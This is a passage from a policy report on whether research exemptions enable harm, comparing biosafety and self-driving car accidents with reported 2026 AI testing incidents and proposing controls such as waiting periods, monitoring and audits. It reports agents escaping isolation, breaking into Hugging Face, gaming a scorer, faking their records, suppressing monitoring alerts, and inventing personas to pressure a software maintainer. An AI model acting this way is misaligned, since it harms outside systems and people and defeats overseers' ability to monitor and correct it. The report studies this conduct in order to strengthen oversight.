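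In both cases the high-containment laboratory worked as intended, but people removed the material because they misjudged what it could do. Having a second person check the material before the transfer would probably have prevented more harm than stronger physical containment. An AI developer could make the same mistake by moving a model off an isolated computer after a test failed to reveal its abilities.

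In August 2007, foot-and-mouth disease, which affects cattle and other farm animals, broke out near a site at Pirbright, in southern England, that a government institute shared with a private vaccine maker. Investigators concluded that the virus had probably leaked from old, damaged drains. The site's occupants had known for years that the drains needed work but had not agreed on who would pay. The disease reached eight farms, and an official review estimated that the outbreak cost the government and the livestock industry about £147 million.

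Britain's agriculture department licensed the Pirbright site and paid for much of its research. An inspector in that position has a reason to avoid findings that would interrupt the work or require expensive repairs. The government later moved inspections to the Health and Safety Executive, an independent safety regulator. Utah's AI office has a similar conflict of interest.

### Work outside the rules

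Other failures happened because no rule applied, or because nobody knew that one did. In 2009, a researcher at the University of Chicago died after catching plague from a weakened strain. The strain was excluded from the select agent rules because scientists considered it harmless to healthy people, but the researcher had an undiagnosed condition that probably made it dangerous. The programme's record of no deaths does not include this one because the strain was not a select agent, so that record depends partly on which strains the list excludes.

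In 2014, government scientists clearing out a cold-storage room near Washington found vials of smallpox that had probably been there since the 1950s. Only two laboratories in the world had permission to hold the virus. The American rules were strict enough, but inspectors can't enforce them in places they don't know hold the virus.

The Reedley case is the best-known example of a private laboratory that officials missed. In December 2022, a local official in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose running from a warehouse that was supposed to be empty. The building housed an unlicensed laboratory with about 1,000 mice, medical test kits and containers labelled with the names of pathogens. The business had no federal research grant, so the NIH's rules did not apply. Federal inspectors later reported finding no select agents. A committee of the House of Representatives criticised the CDC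 for relying on labels and declining to test the samples.

The Reedley laboratory seems to have been a test-kit business more than a research centre, and there is no good evidence that it infected anyone outside. Prosecutors charged its operator over the kits and false statements to officials. The case is still a useful test of what the rules cover, because the laboratory's discovery depended on an observant local official. American law did not generally require private laboratories to tell the federal government that they were working with pathogens outside the select agent list.

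Biosafety law can cover privately funded research. Canada requires a licence for most work with human pathogens above the lowest risk group, regardless of who pays, and licensed laboratories must report accidents. The European directives also cover private firms, but only for work with modified organisms. An unlicensed operator could still hide, but would break the law by starting work, so officials could act without first identifying an especially dangerous organism.

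For AI, too, the right remedy depends on the kind of failure. Covering more laboratories would not have fixed the drains at Pirbright. The warehouse in Reedley was unregistered, so inspectors would have missed it even if they had checked registered laboratories more thoroughly. Most frontier AI developers are more like a large private laboratory whose location is well known but whose work few outsiders may examine.

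### Missing reports and a missing denominator

Nobody knows how many laboratory accidents happen. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* finds that no existing list is complete, partly because the case studies behind the lists depend on people reporting their own accidents. Comparing counts made by different methods gives some idea of how many accidents go uncounted.

| Where the count comes from | Period | Infections | Average per year |
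| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Publications and media, worldwide (Blacksell and colleagues) | 2000–2021 | 309 | 14 |
| Publications, United States | 2000–2009 | 34 | 3 |
| Survey, Belgium | 2007–2012 | 94 | 16 |
| Select agent reports, United States | 2004–2010 | 11 | 2 |
| Incidents reported in Canada | 2016–2021 | 9 | 2 |

The Belgian survey reported in the Asia-Pacific review found more infections per year in a country of about 11 million people than Blacksell and colleagues could find in publications from the whole world. The studies may have defined an infection differently, but such a gap is hard to explain without a great deal of under-reporting.

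*Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022) describes only nine incidents that led to infections, although reporting is mandatory nationwide. Canadian laboratories may be safer, or staff may disclose in an anonymous survey what they would not tell a regulator. Most of the infected people were well educated and had years of experience, so more training for beginners would not be enough.

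Scientists have reasons not to report accidents, since a laboratory can lose its funding and a scientist their reputation. They may also mistake a mild infection for ordinary illness. Reports can also arrive late, as they did in the gene therapy trials before Jesse Gelsinger's death. In 2014, CDC staff learned that the agency had sent out a flu sample contaminated with a much more dangerous strain, but the agency's leaders did not hear of it for about six weeks. Governments have hidden accidents too. After anthrax escaped from a Soviet military site in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, officials blamed contaminated meat for over a decade.

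The NIH's proposal to publish every incident report could help outsiders spot patterns, but might make staff less willing to report. Aviation regulators often counter this problem by protecting people who promptly report honest mistakes. A laboratory system could publish what happened while protecting the person who reported it and penalizing concealment.

Even a complete list of accidents would not give an accident rate without a denominator, such as the number of laboratories or hours worked. The influenza paper reports 1,362 level 3 laboratories in the United States in 2008 but only a rough worldwide estimate of several thousand. Select agents are the exception, because every approved worker is on a register, and there were 10,639 of them in 2010. If the number was similar throughout 2004 to 2010, the 11 reported infections amount to about 1.5 a year for every 10,000 people with access.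 This rate is still rough, because some of those people may work with the organisms daily and others hardly ever.

A low rate among workers is also weak evidence about the chance of an epidemic. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026) lists 70 reported leaks that led to outbreaks among the wider public. Its best-studied cases include a faulty polio vaccine in 1955 and the Soviet anthrax release, so the list extends well beyond ordinary research laboratories. It also includes the influenza strain that reappeared in 1977 after about two decades and spread around the world. Many scientists suspect it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial, but nobody has established which.

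## Whether exemptions have enabled harm by AI systems under test

AI has a much shorter accident record than medicine or biosafety. If a model under test breaks into another company's computers, the accident shows that testing can hurt outsiders, but not that a research exemption was to blame. The exemption is to blame only if the system was outside a legal duty because it was research, the duty would otherwise have applied, and obeying it would have prevented the harm or sped up the response.

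An exemption enabled a harm only if it lifted a legal duty that would otherwise have applied, and complying with that duty would have helped prevent the harm. If the law imposed no such duty on anyone, ending the exemption would have changed nothing. If the duty did apply and the company broke it, the problem was enforcement. Whether compliance would have helped is partly guesswork, because nobody can rerun an accident, but investigators' findings often reduce the uncertainty.

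### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. It ran the models as agents, which are copies of a model that use software tools to work through a task. It reduced their safeguards for the tests but tried to isolate them from the internet and from one another. The agents got past this isolation and attacked Hugging Face.

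OpenAI had several warnings. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its accompanying technical report. The date Hugging Face shut the agents out comes from Dubach.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to an ExploitGym test and decide not to stop the test |
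| 4–5 July | Agents cause an outage, and staff discover that agents have taken control of an internal service |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems, until Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19–20 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to its own agents, and it informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

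The tests resumed only two days after staff had found agents in control of an internal service. According to OpenAI, the leaders handling that problem did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. OpenAI concedes in its blog post that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but its technical report, published the same day, uses "could" instead of "should".

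At Hugging Face, the agents ran their own commands on 41 production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reported that the agents also reached five customer datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) found no sign that anyone had tampered with the models and datasets it hosts for the public. Inside OpenAI, agents read 956 stored secrets and gained administrator access to part of the company's cloud systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI says its customers' data was not affected.

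An internal OpenAI research model did most of the damage at Hugging Face. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. Only a few staff used it, and OpenAI says it never intended to release the model. A version of GPT-5.6 Sol with reduced safeguards also took part. OpenAI sells GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for roughly 5% of the activity, according to Greenblatt's summary of the outside inquiry (2026).

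### What the outside inquiry could examine

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

The inquiry corrected OpenAI's initial claim in July that the models attacked Hugging Face to take test solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that, within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how to produce the answers. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because it might reject answers they had obtained by cheating.

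But the inquiry was limited. The three investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices, over three visits, to answer seven questions. OpenAI restricted them to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the May warning and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. They could not judge how well the company's safeguards had worked, and they could not run the main model because OpenAI had shut it down. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts to read and relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

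OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published version, apart from the scope and terms of the inquiry. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. They also admit that they did not want to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their judgements about drafting and redactions. Anthropic has agreed to a longer METR review of its own testing incidents, which will initially last eight weeks. METR told The Decoder that a full inquiry into why a model misbehaved could take weeks or months.

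These limits matter for the causal test because whether a legal duty would have helped depends largely on why staff did not act on the warnings in May and June. Nearly all the public evidence about that comes from OpenAI.

### Whether the law reached OpenAI's tests

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that this duty begins when a provider places a model on the market, which OpenAI never did with the model that led the attack. Andrš argues that the Act may cover such models anyway, but this is unsettled. OpenAI could also rely on the Act's exclusion for development work. That exclusion does not cover real-world testing, however, and a regulator might argue that the work became real-world testing when agents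 began attacking real servers.

The Act applies more clearly to GPT-5.6 Sol if that model was already on sale in Europe. The European Commission's strongest case against OpenAI would then concern GPT-5.6 Sol, even though it did only about a twentieth of the work.

If Article 55 did not cover the main model, that was because it was still a research model, and the reporting duty would have applied if OpenAI had been selling it. But the duty would not have helped, because OpenAI could not report the attack before noticing it. The Code of Practice gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach that involves their model. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection and told the public a day later.

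California's SB 53 does not exempt research, so it covered OpenAI's tests from the start. But a break-in that injures nobody is not reportable on its own, so the only ground for a report would be that the agents had deceived OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had faked parts of their own records in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, mostly in small trials. The agents were usually trying to fool the scorer and rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. ExploitGym tests hacking, so SB 53's exclusion for tests designed to elicit deception should not apply. Whether fooling a scorer counts as subverting a developer's controls is debatable, and the behaviour would also have to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Even if OpenAI did have to report, its deadline would have been 15 days after discovery, about two weeks after it disclosed the incident publicly.

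Officials have mostly turned to general law. In a joint letter, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records and to stop the tests until it could show they were safe, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The letter mentions possible breaches of consumer protection and privacy law. Alabama has also sent the company a subpoena.

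California sued OpenAI on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state considers the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security. The claims rest on unfair competition law and public nuisance, neither of which depends on whether a model is on sale. The state wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 for each proven violation by each of two OpenAI entities. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

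The state did not need an AI law to bring this suit, but it did not sue until four months after the attack. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack, it did not know which model was responsible or whose model it was. If OpenAI had stayed silent, Hugging Face might have had nobody to sue.

### Which duties would have stopped the break-in

A duty to stop and investigate, like the FDA's clinical hold on a drug trial, would probably have prevented the attack. Staff understood on 27 June that agents were misusing an internal service, and on 5 July they found that agents controlled it. OpenAI cleaned up the service and resumed its tests within two days, without working out what the agents had been doing. It has since adopted a stricter rule that staff should pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The June alert was genuine,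 so had the rule been in place and had staff classed the alert as among the most severe, they should have paused the test two weeks before agents entered Hugging Face.

Better monitoring might also have prevented the break-in. OpenAI already used automated monitors to read the reasoning of many models in training and of most coding agents its staff used, but it did not use them in these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably too favourable, because OpenAI improved those monitors using what it learned from the incident. Even so, it is hard to argue that the research required running the tests without monitors, because monitoring a model does not usually invalidate the results.

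Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 expressly requires a developer to monitor its tests in this way or to stop them after an alert, whether or not the model is on sale. The research exclusion may have meant that OpenAI did not have to file a report in Europe, but these missing duties were the ones most likely to have prevented the harm.

### The AI Security Institute's test

A similar incident happened a few days later at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which was giving seven models a hacking challenge on a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of 122 runs went beyond the challenge and acted against real people or organisations a total of 19 times.

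Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. A maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they did not have to escape. It had also turned off the filters that block help with hacking. In some runs, faulty instructions made the challenge look impossible, and many of the tasks discussed on OpenAI's message board may likewise have had no solution. But some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed.

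The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI publicly disclosed the Hugging Face accident. Public disclosure of one accident was therefore not enough to prevent the next, even at an expert organisation. AISI admits that it was too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved. It also had no system for monitoring the test as it ran, so the security alert came from general network monitoring on 28 July, three days after the activity began. AISI ended every run within an hour of the alert.

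Britain has no general AI statute, so AISI had no AI-specific duty to be exempt from. SB 53 probably did not require Anthropic to report the incident, since the agent had deceived a stranger rather than its developer, and nobody was hurt. A rule against unnecessary internet access would very probably have prevented the incident, and it would have been practical because AISI already used finer network controls in all its other tests.

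Mythos 5 became more dangerous because testers ran it without filters and with an open connection. Its release status made little difference. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reported that Anthropic was already offering the model to invited organisations. A law that relaxes its rules before release and doesn't cover testing after it would miss this kind of risk, as would one that regulates developers but not the outside bodies that test their models.

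### Uber's crash in Arizona

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road.

The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software repeatedly misclassified her, and Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside a crossing. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, to stop the two systems from interfering. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with the factory braking switched on, and the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them.

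The driver, who was the last safeguard, was looking at a phone. Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one a few months earlier. Like OpenAI, Uber had been warned internally. Five days before the crash, a manager in its testing group had emailed executives about unsafe cars and poorly trained drivers.

Arizona required no permit to test self-driving cars, and in 2015 its governor had ordered state agencies to support such tests. Uber sent its cars there in December 2016, after California cancelled their registrations because the company refused to apply for a testing permit. Arizona had chosen not to have a rule on testing, partly to attract companies like Uber, so Uber was not exempt from one.

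Federal law did include a research exemption, which lets established carmakers test vehicles that do not meet federal safety standards. It made no difference in this case because the car had begun as an ordinary Volvo that met those standards, and no federal standard at the time required automatic emergency braking.

It is less clear that a permit would have saved Herzberg. Uber gave in and obtained a California permit in March 2017. California required trained test drivers, insurance and crash reports, but not a second crew member or live monitoring of the driver, so Uber could probably have run the same test there legally. The Safety Board primarily blamed the driver's distraction, but also Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak supervision of drivers and Arizona's insufficient oversight. It recommended that states require companies to submit a plan for managing such risks, and have experts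 review it, before testing begins. This might well have prevented the death, because a competent reviewer would have asked what would happen if the only driver stopped paying attention. When Uber resumed road tests, it put two people in each car, monitored them and left Volvo's automatic emergency braking on.

### Cruise's crash in San Francisco

Cruise, a self-driving car company owned mostly by General Motors, operated under the kind of permit that Arizona lacked. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked but still hit her. Its software then misread the collision and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

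Cruise's system was no longer at the research stage, because the company had already moved from California's testing permits to one for commercial use. The state was watching it closely, and in August, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the California Department of Motor Vehicles had persuaded the company to halve its fleet in the city. Having fewer cars on the road presumably reduced the risk, but it did not fix the software fault that injured the pedestrian.

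The day after the crash, Cruise staff met officials and tried to show them the full video, but did not mention that the car had dragged the pedestrian. Lawyers Cruise hired to investigate later found that a poor internet connection may have kept some officials from seeing that part. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned of the dragging from another government agency. It received the full video on 13 October and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise also left the dragging out of its early written reports to the federal road safety regulator.

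Cruise was subject to the duty to report and violated it. Complete disclosure might have taken the cars off the road up to three weeks sooner, though it could not have prevented the crash. Cruise later paid $1.5 million to the federal regulator and a $500,000 criminal fine for a false report, both small sums for a company backed by General Motors. Losing its permits hurt Cruise far more. A reporting duty is easier to enforce when the regulator can also stop the activity.

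### Exemptions, permits and missing rules

| Case | Legal position | What would probably have helped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | Perhaps exempt in the EU; covered in California, but probably with no duty to report | Stopping the tests after an alert, and monitoring them |
| AISI, 2026 | No AI-specific rule | Limiting internet access |
| Uber, 2018 | No state permit scheme for tests | Expert review of a safety plan |
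| Cruise, 2023 | Permit with reporting duties | An honest report, though only after the crash |

None of these cases shows that a research exemption caused the harm. The Hugging Face case comes closest, but there the exemption may have removed a duty to report, and OpenAI reported promptly once it knew. Theranos, with its unreviewed blood tests, is a stronger example from medicine. The historical evidence that exemptions have enabled harm by AI is therefore weak. There is much stronger evidence that AI under test can harm outsiders and that the law has often had no suitable rule for it.

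However, the causal test may understate the role of exemptions. The test is whether an existing duty would have helped, but lawmakers wrote most existing duties for products. If they exclude research from the start, they have little reason to work out what a safe test requires, so no suitable duty will exist when an accident happens. The lack of a rule may therefore be partly a lasting effect of the exclusion. This is plausible for the AI Act, which regulates real-world tests in detail but not laboratory tests. It is less plausible for California, which included internal use in its law and still has no rule on stopping a dangerous test.

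The car crashes also weaken the case for permits as such. California's permit let the state remove Cruise from the roads, but Arizona had no permit scheme and its governor still suspended Uber's tests only eight days after Herzberg's death. How quickly each state acted depended more on how soon its officials knew what had happened. It was obvious that a car had killed Herzberg, whereas Cruise's officials knew something about their crash that the state did not.

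### Incidents nobody counts

The four cases are well known because they went wrong in public and investigators wrote about them, so they are not a representative sample. Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched in its July tests never found the message board. No public count exists of the AI tests that companies run without harming anyone. Judging research by its worst accidents makes it look more dangerous than it is. Released products have also faced serious accusations. Boone reports that at least eight states were already suing OpenAI over claims that its public chatbot hurts children and encourages people to harm themselves or others.

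Unreported incidents make the public record understate how often tests go wrong. California alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 tests, although it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The allegation is unproven, and some of the incidents may have been trivial. SB 53 would probably not have required OpenAI to report most of them.

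The sudden run of cases in the summer of 2026 probably reflects more searching for incidents as well as more capable models. In the weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic and Meta both said that their models had hacked real systems during tests. In one of Anthropic's cases, Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to a public software library. AISI searched about 40,000 transcripts of old tests for similar behaviour.

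All the AI incidents of that summer were break-ins or attempted break-ins, which leave traces on somebody else's computers. Hugging Face could detect one because it had a security team and automated tools. A small business might have noticed nothing. Sabotage of a later model's training would be even harder to detect, since no outsider would have records of it. Even the developer's records may not be reliable. According to California's complaint, OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off.

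## Which controls an exemption for AI research would need

An exemption can only relax existing duties, so suppose a law treats internal use of a frontier model much like release, and requires full outside testing and a detailed report to the regulator. A research exemption would let a developer postpone the testing and the report while it trains, tests and tries out a model, provided it accepts some conditions. The main proposals for those conditions all date from 2026, and none is law yet.

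### Who qualifies

A developer has to know whether the rules cover a model before it knows what the model can do. California and New York address this by setting a threshold for training computation, but the threshold doesn't reflect the added danger when a developer removes an older model's safeguards.

Some proposals compare a new model with earlier ones instead. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, a post by annawang (2026) on the forum LessWrong, would cover a whole family of models once any checkpoint in it is substantially more capable than the last model to complete a waiting period. It would also set a minimum level of ability to keep harmless models out. Delaney and colleagues would cover an internal system if it is riskier than anything the developer has released, for example because it is more capable, has fewer safeguards, or was trained in a way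 that makes hidden goals harder to rule out.

The test in Delaney and colleagues is better at catching helpful-only models, which may be no more capable than the public version but are much easier to misuse. But it would let a company that has already released a dangerous model keep equally dangerous ones in-house without further reports, while a cautious company that has released nothing would have to report on everything. A baseline set by the regulator would hold both companies to the same standard.

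Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, would apply new rules only to companies at or near the frontier, according to Parekh's *AI* (2026), a newsletter summary of his plan. This would spare start-ups, but a secretive laboratory could reach the frontier before any official noticed. Training computation is therefore still useful as an early warning. A developer would register when it began a large enough training run, and the conditions it faced would then depend on tests of the model. Because the developer runs the first tests, annawang would penalise one that wrongly treated a model as not covered, but does not specify the size of the penalty in the post.

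### What to file, and how long to wait

Under annawang's proposal, a developer sends an auditor a hash, which is a short string computed from a checkpoint's file of weights. Changing a single weight changes the hash, but nobody can work back from the hash to the weights, so the filing reveals almost nothing about the model. The developer's staff may then use that checkpoint only for safety testing until a fixed number of days has passed. The wait would start at 10 days but might need to grow, perhaps to 90, because stronger models have problems that take longer to appear, such as those that arise when many copies work together.

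Amodei instead wants to stop AI from improving itself faster than people can follow. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) lists a "speed limit" among five principles for legislation. A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future frontier models, and an agency could lengthen the wait (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*).

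Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the wait for itself. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributed the difference to competition and pressure from investors. Häggström calculates that 14-day waits over six generations of models would total at most 84 days, which he considers hopelessly inadequate.

| Proposal | Wait | What the developer may not do meanwhile |
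| --- | --- | --- |
| annawang | 10 days, perhaps rising to 90 | Use the checkpoint for anything except safety testing |
| Amodei's proposed law | Perhaps 60 to 90 days at first | Use a much stronger model to improve future models |
| Anthropic's voluntary rule | 14 days | The same, though safety and security work may go ahead |
| AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that annawang cites | Nine months after training | Use the model for any AI research |

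The shorter waits leave too little time for outside testing. Under the EU's Code of Practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, according to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. A 14-day wait contains only ten business days. METR had access to GPT-5 for four weeks before its release and spent three of them on active testing. A 30-day wait, the same length as the one for new drug trials, would just about cover the Code's minimum. If Anthropic had filed Mythos Preview on the day it opened the model to staff, a 30-day wait would have left 12 days of internal use before partners received it.

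The proposals also block different uses. Under Amodei's rule, engineers could use a day-old model for ordinary coding, which may involve much the same access to company systems as AI research. Somebody would also have to decide whether repairing training software counts as improving future models. The rule annawang proposes is easier to enforce because it blocks nearly every use. A law could combine the two by requiring a wait of 30 days before any ordinary use and 60 days before the model helps build its successor. The second wait would be longer because a hidden flaw could do more lasting damage there.

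Neither wait would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because it happened during testing, which both proposals allow from the start. A developer could also do little testing during the wait. An auditor should therefore have to confirm in writing, at the end of the wait, that the agreed tests took place. Confirming this is much easier than certifying that the model is safe.

The wait should apply to internal use even if the company also delays public release. *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against delaying release without also delaying development and internal use. Otherwise the company keeps using the model to build stronger ones while the public falls further behind.

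A regulator needs more than a fingerprint. Delaney and colleagues propose that the developer write a safety case, a structured argument that using the model is acceptably safe. It covers whether the model has the means to cause serious harm, whether it has a motive, and whether the company's controls would leave it an opportunity. The same questions apply to a malicious employee. Arguments that a model lacks the means will probably fail first, because models keep getting more capable. Delaney and colleagues also ask developers to present the strongest objections to their own conclusions and explain any evidence they leave out.

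One part of their standard is too generous, because a developer need only show that internal use adds no meaningful risk beyond that of AI already available to the public. As public models become more dangerous, developers could use the same argument to justify more dangerous internal ones.

### Models that change every week, and emergencies

annawang's rule could work even for a model that engineers adjust every week, although each round of fine-tuning produces a new hash. The main effect would be a delay. With a 30-day wait, staff would always be using a version at least 30 days old while newer ones waited. Training could continue, because annawang does not count it as internal use. annawang rejects a ban on further training during the wait, partly because developers would then submit fewer checkpoints for testing.

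Auditors could not test every version, so only significant changes would need approval, as under the American device rules. Delaney and colleagues would not require a new safety case for a single new tool or a corrected bug, but would require one if the model's means, motive or opportunity had increased. A report every three months would catch small changes that had added up.

Another weakness of the hash is that it covers only the weights. If engineers give a model internet access, the hash stays the same even though the model has become far more dangerous. The filing therefore also needs to list who may use the model, which tools and computers it can reach, and what it may do with them.

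Waiting to release a model could sometimes be dangerous, for example if a harmful model were already causing damage and a developer had just trained another that could stop it. In such cases, annawang would let the auditor release one named checkpoint early, solely to respond to that incident. A public body would then confirm or revoke the decision. The auditor might be reluctant to refuse a client in a crisis, so permission should also lapse after a few days unless the public body has confirmed it.

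### What the model may touch

The limits could depend on what the model can access, which an inspector can check. A new model would first run on isolated computers. A small group of named staff would then use it on copies of the company's code, and only later would it reach the systems that train other models. At every stage, the developer would need a working monitor and someone on duty with authority to stop the model. OpenAI adopted a rule of this kind only after the Hugging Face break-in.

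From the first day of the isolated stage, safety researchers could remove a model's safeguards, train it to deceive or study its weights, provided that the developer names the staff involved, records what they do and deletes or locks away the altered weights afterwards. They could not use the same version for everyday coding.

The proposals leave some doubt about what counts as safety work. The exception in annawang's rule is for "safety testing", which might not cover an interpretability study. Anthropic's voluntary rule has a wider exception for safety and security work in general. A model that rewrites the company's security software is doing safety work, but it needs access to live systems. Pistillo's distinction between research on a model and research by it would be a better dividing line. Scientists could study a model in isolation at any time, but would have to complete the waiting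 period before using it for other work.

### What to report, and how fast

Most existing rules require a report only after harm has occurred. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) finds that this is true of all four kinds of serious incident in the EU's AI Act, with a partial exception for breaches of fundamental rights. But a developer may see its model help with a weapon, or find that someone has copied the weights, without learning what happened next. The paper argues for earlier reporting when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single party can see both the danger and its consequences.

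Those conditions take judgement to apply, and staff may disagree about them during an incident. An exemption allows a simpler reporting trigger, because the developer has already listed what its model may access. The developer would have to report any action outside that list, even if it caused no harm. Staff could check events against the list, which should limit reports of odd but harmless behaviour.

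Staff should stop the model before they start writing the incident report. The Code of Practice allows 2 to 15 days to report a serious incident, depending on severity. If a model has reached somebody else's computers, a 24-hour deadline would be more sensible, since the victim may not know about it. The first report would contain little more than the facts, and the explanation could follow.

Delaney and colleagues would give developers 14 days to provide a full update when events have undermined a safety case. That is reasonable for writing the update, but it is a long time to keep running a model whose safety argument has failed, so the model should return to the isolated stage until the update is ready.

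Regulators also need to know how much AI research the models are doing. In October, Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington advocacy group, proposed requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). Delaney and colleagues suggest measures that could make such disclosures comparable, including the amount of computing used for experiments designed by AI rather than by people, and the share of engineering tasks in the company's own code that the model can complete.

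Disclosure would give officials early warning that research was speeding up, but it would not by itself stop the research or prove that the reported figures were right. Charnock and colleagues think companies have only weak incentives to mislead in their reports, though they admit that a developer could understate its risks if no outsider can check. Anthropic's public and private accounts of its research speed differed in 2026, so somebody outside the company needs to see the underlying data.

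### Who checks

The six companies that signed the White House Accord have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. They have also set dates in January for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The auditors may therefore start work before anyone has settled the standards they will apply. The commitment is voluntary, and the companies will choose and pay the auditors themselves.

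The Massachusetts Senate has passed a provision that would require independent testing of the most capable AI models. The provision is part of an economic development bill, and the House version does not include it (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). It will lapse unless both chambers agree by 5 January 2027.

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, compare audits of the model itself, of the systems around it, such as access controls and monitoring, and of the company's decision-making. Tests of the model give the most direct evidence of danger, but they need scarce specialists and go out of date fastest. They may not be feasible for unreleased models that change rapidly. Monitoring and access controls change more slowly, so an auditor of research-stage models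 should spend most of the time on them and test the model mainly when it is about to gain more access. Delaney and colleagues note that arguments based on controls are strongest when people regularly try to break those controls, so the auditor could stage a fake breach and see whether anyone responds.

Confirming that the model under test is the one staff are using is harder. Tang (2026) points out in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* that outsiders currently have no way to do this. An auditor could check the weights on the company's servers against the filed hash, but only on the servers the company reveals. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes cryptographic proofs that a particular model produced a particular response. If these become practical, a company could prove that its logs came from the model it had filed, but not that it had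 no other model in use.

Trade secrets justify controlling how auditors see information, but not withholding it from them. Gomez and colleagues suggest giving auditors different levels of access, letting them read the most sensitive material in a secure room, and limiting how long they can see it. Delaney and colleagues would put details of the defences against malicious employees in a separate confidential annex, since publishing them would help an attacker. Companies could redact the public summary, but they should not decide what the regulator sees. Developers can show unreleased models to outsiders. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their strongest in-house models for a single risk assessment covering all four companies.

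Access by invitation may not be enough. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluators will create meaningful oversight. Amodei's plan for legislation would go further than the Accord. Like bank supervisors, evaluators would work inside companies, with access similar to that of employees, and government or licensed testers could block internal training as well as releases. However, evaluators who spend years inside one company may come to see its problems as its managers do. The regulator could reduce that danger by collecting a fee from developers, assigning the evaluators itself and moving them between companies.

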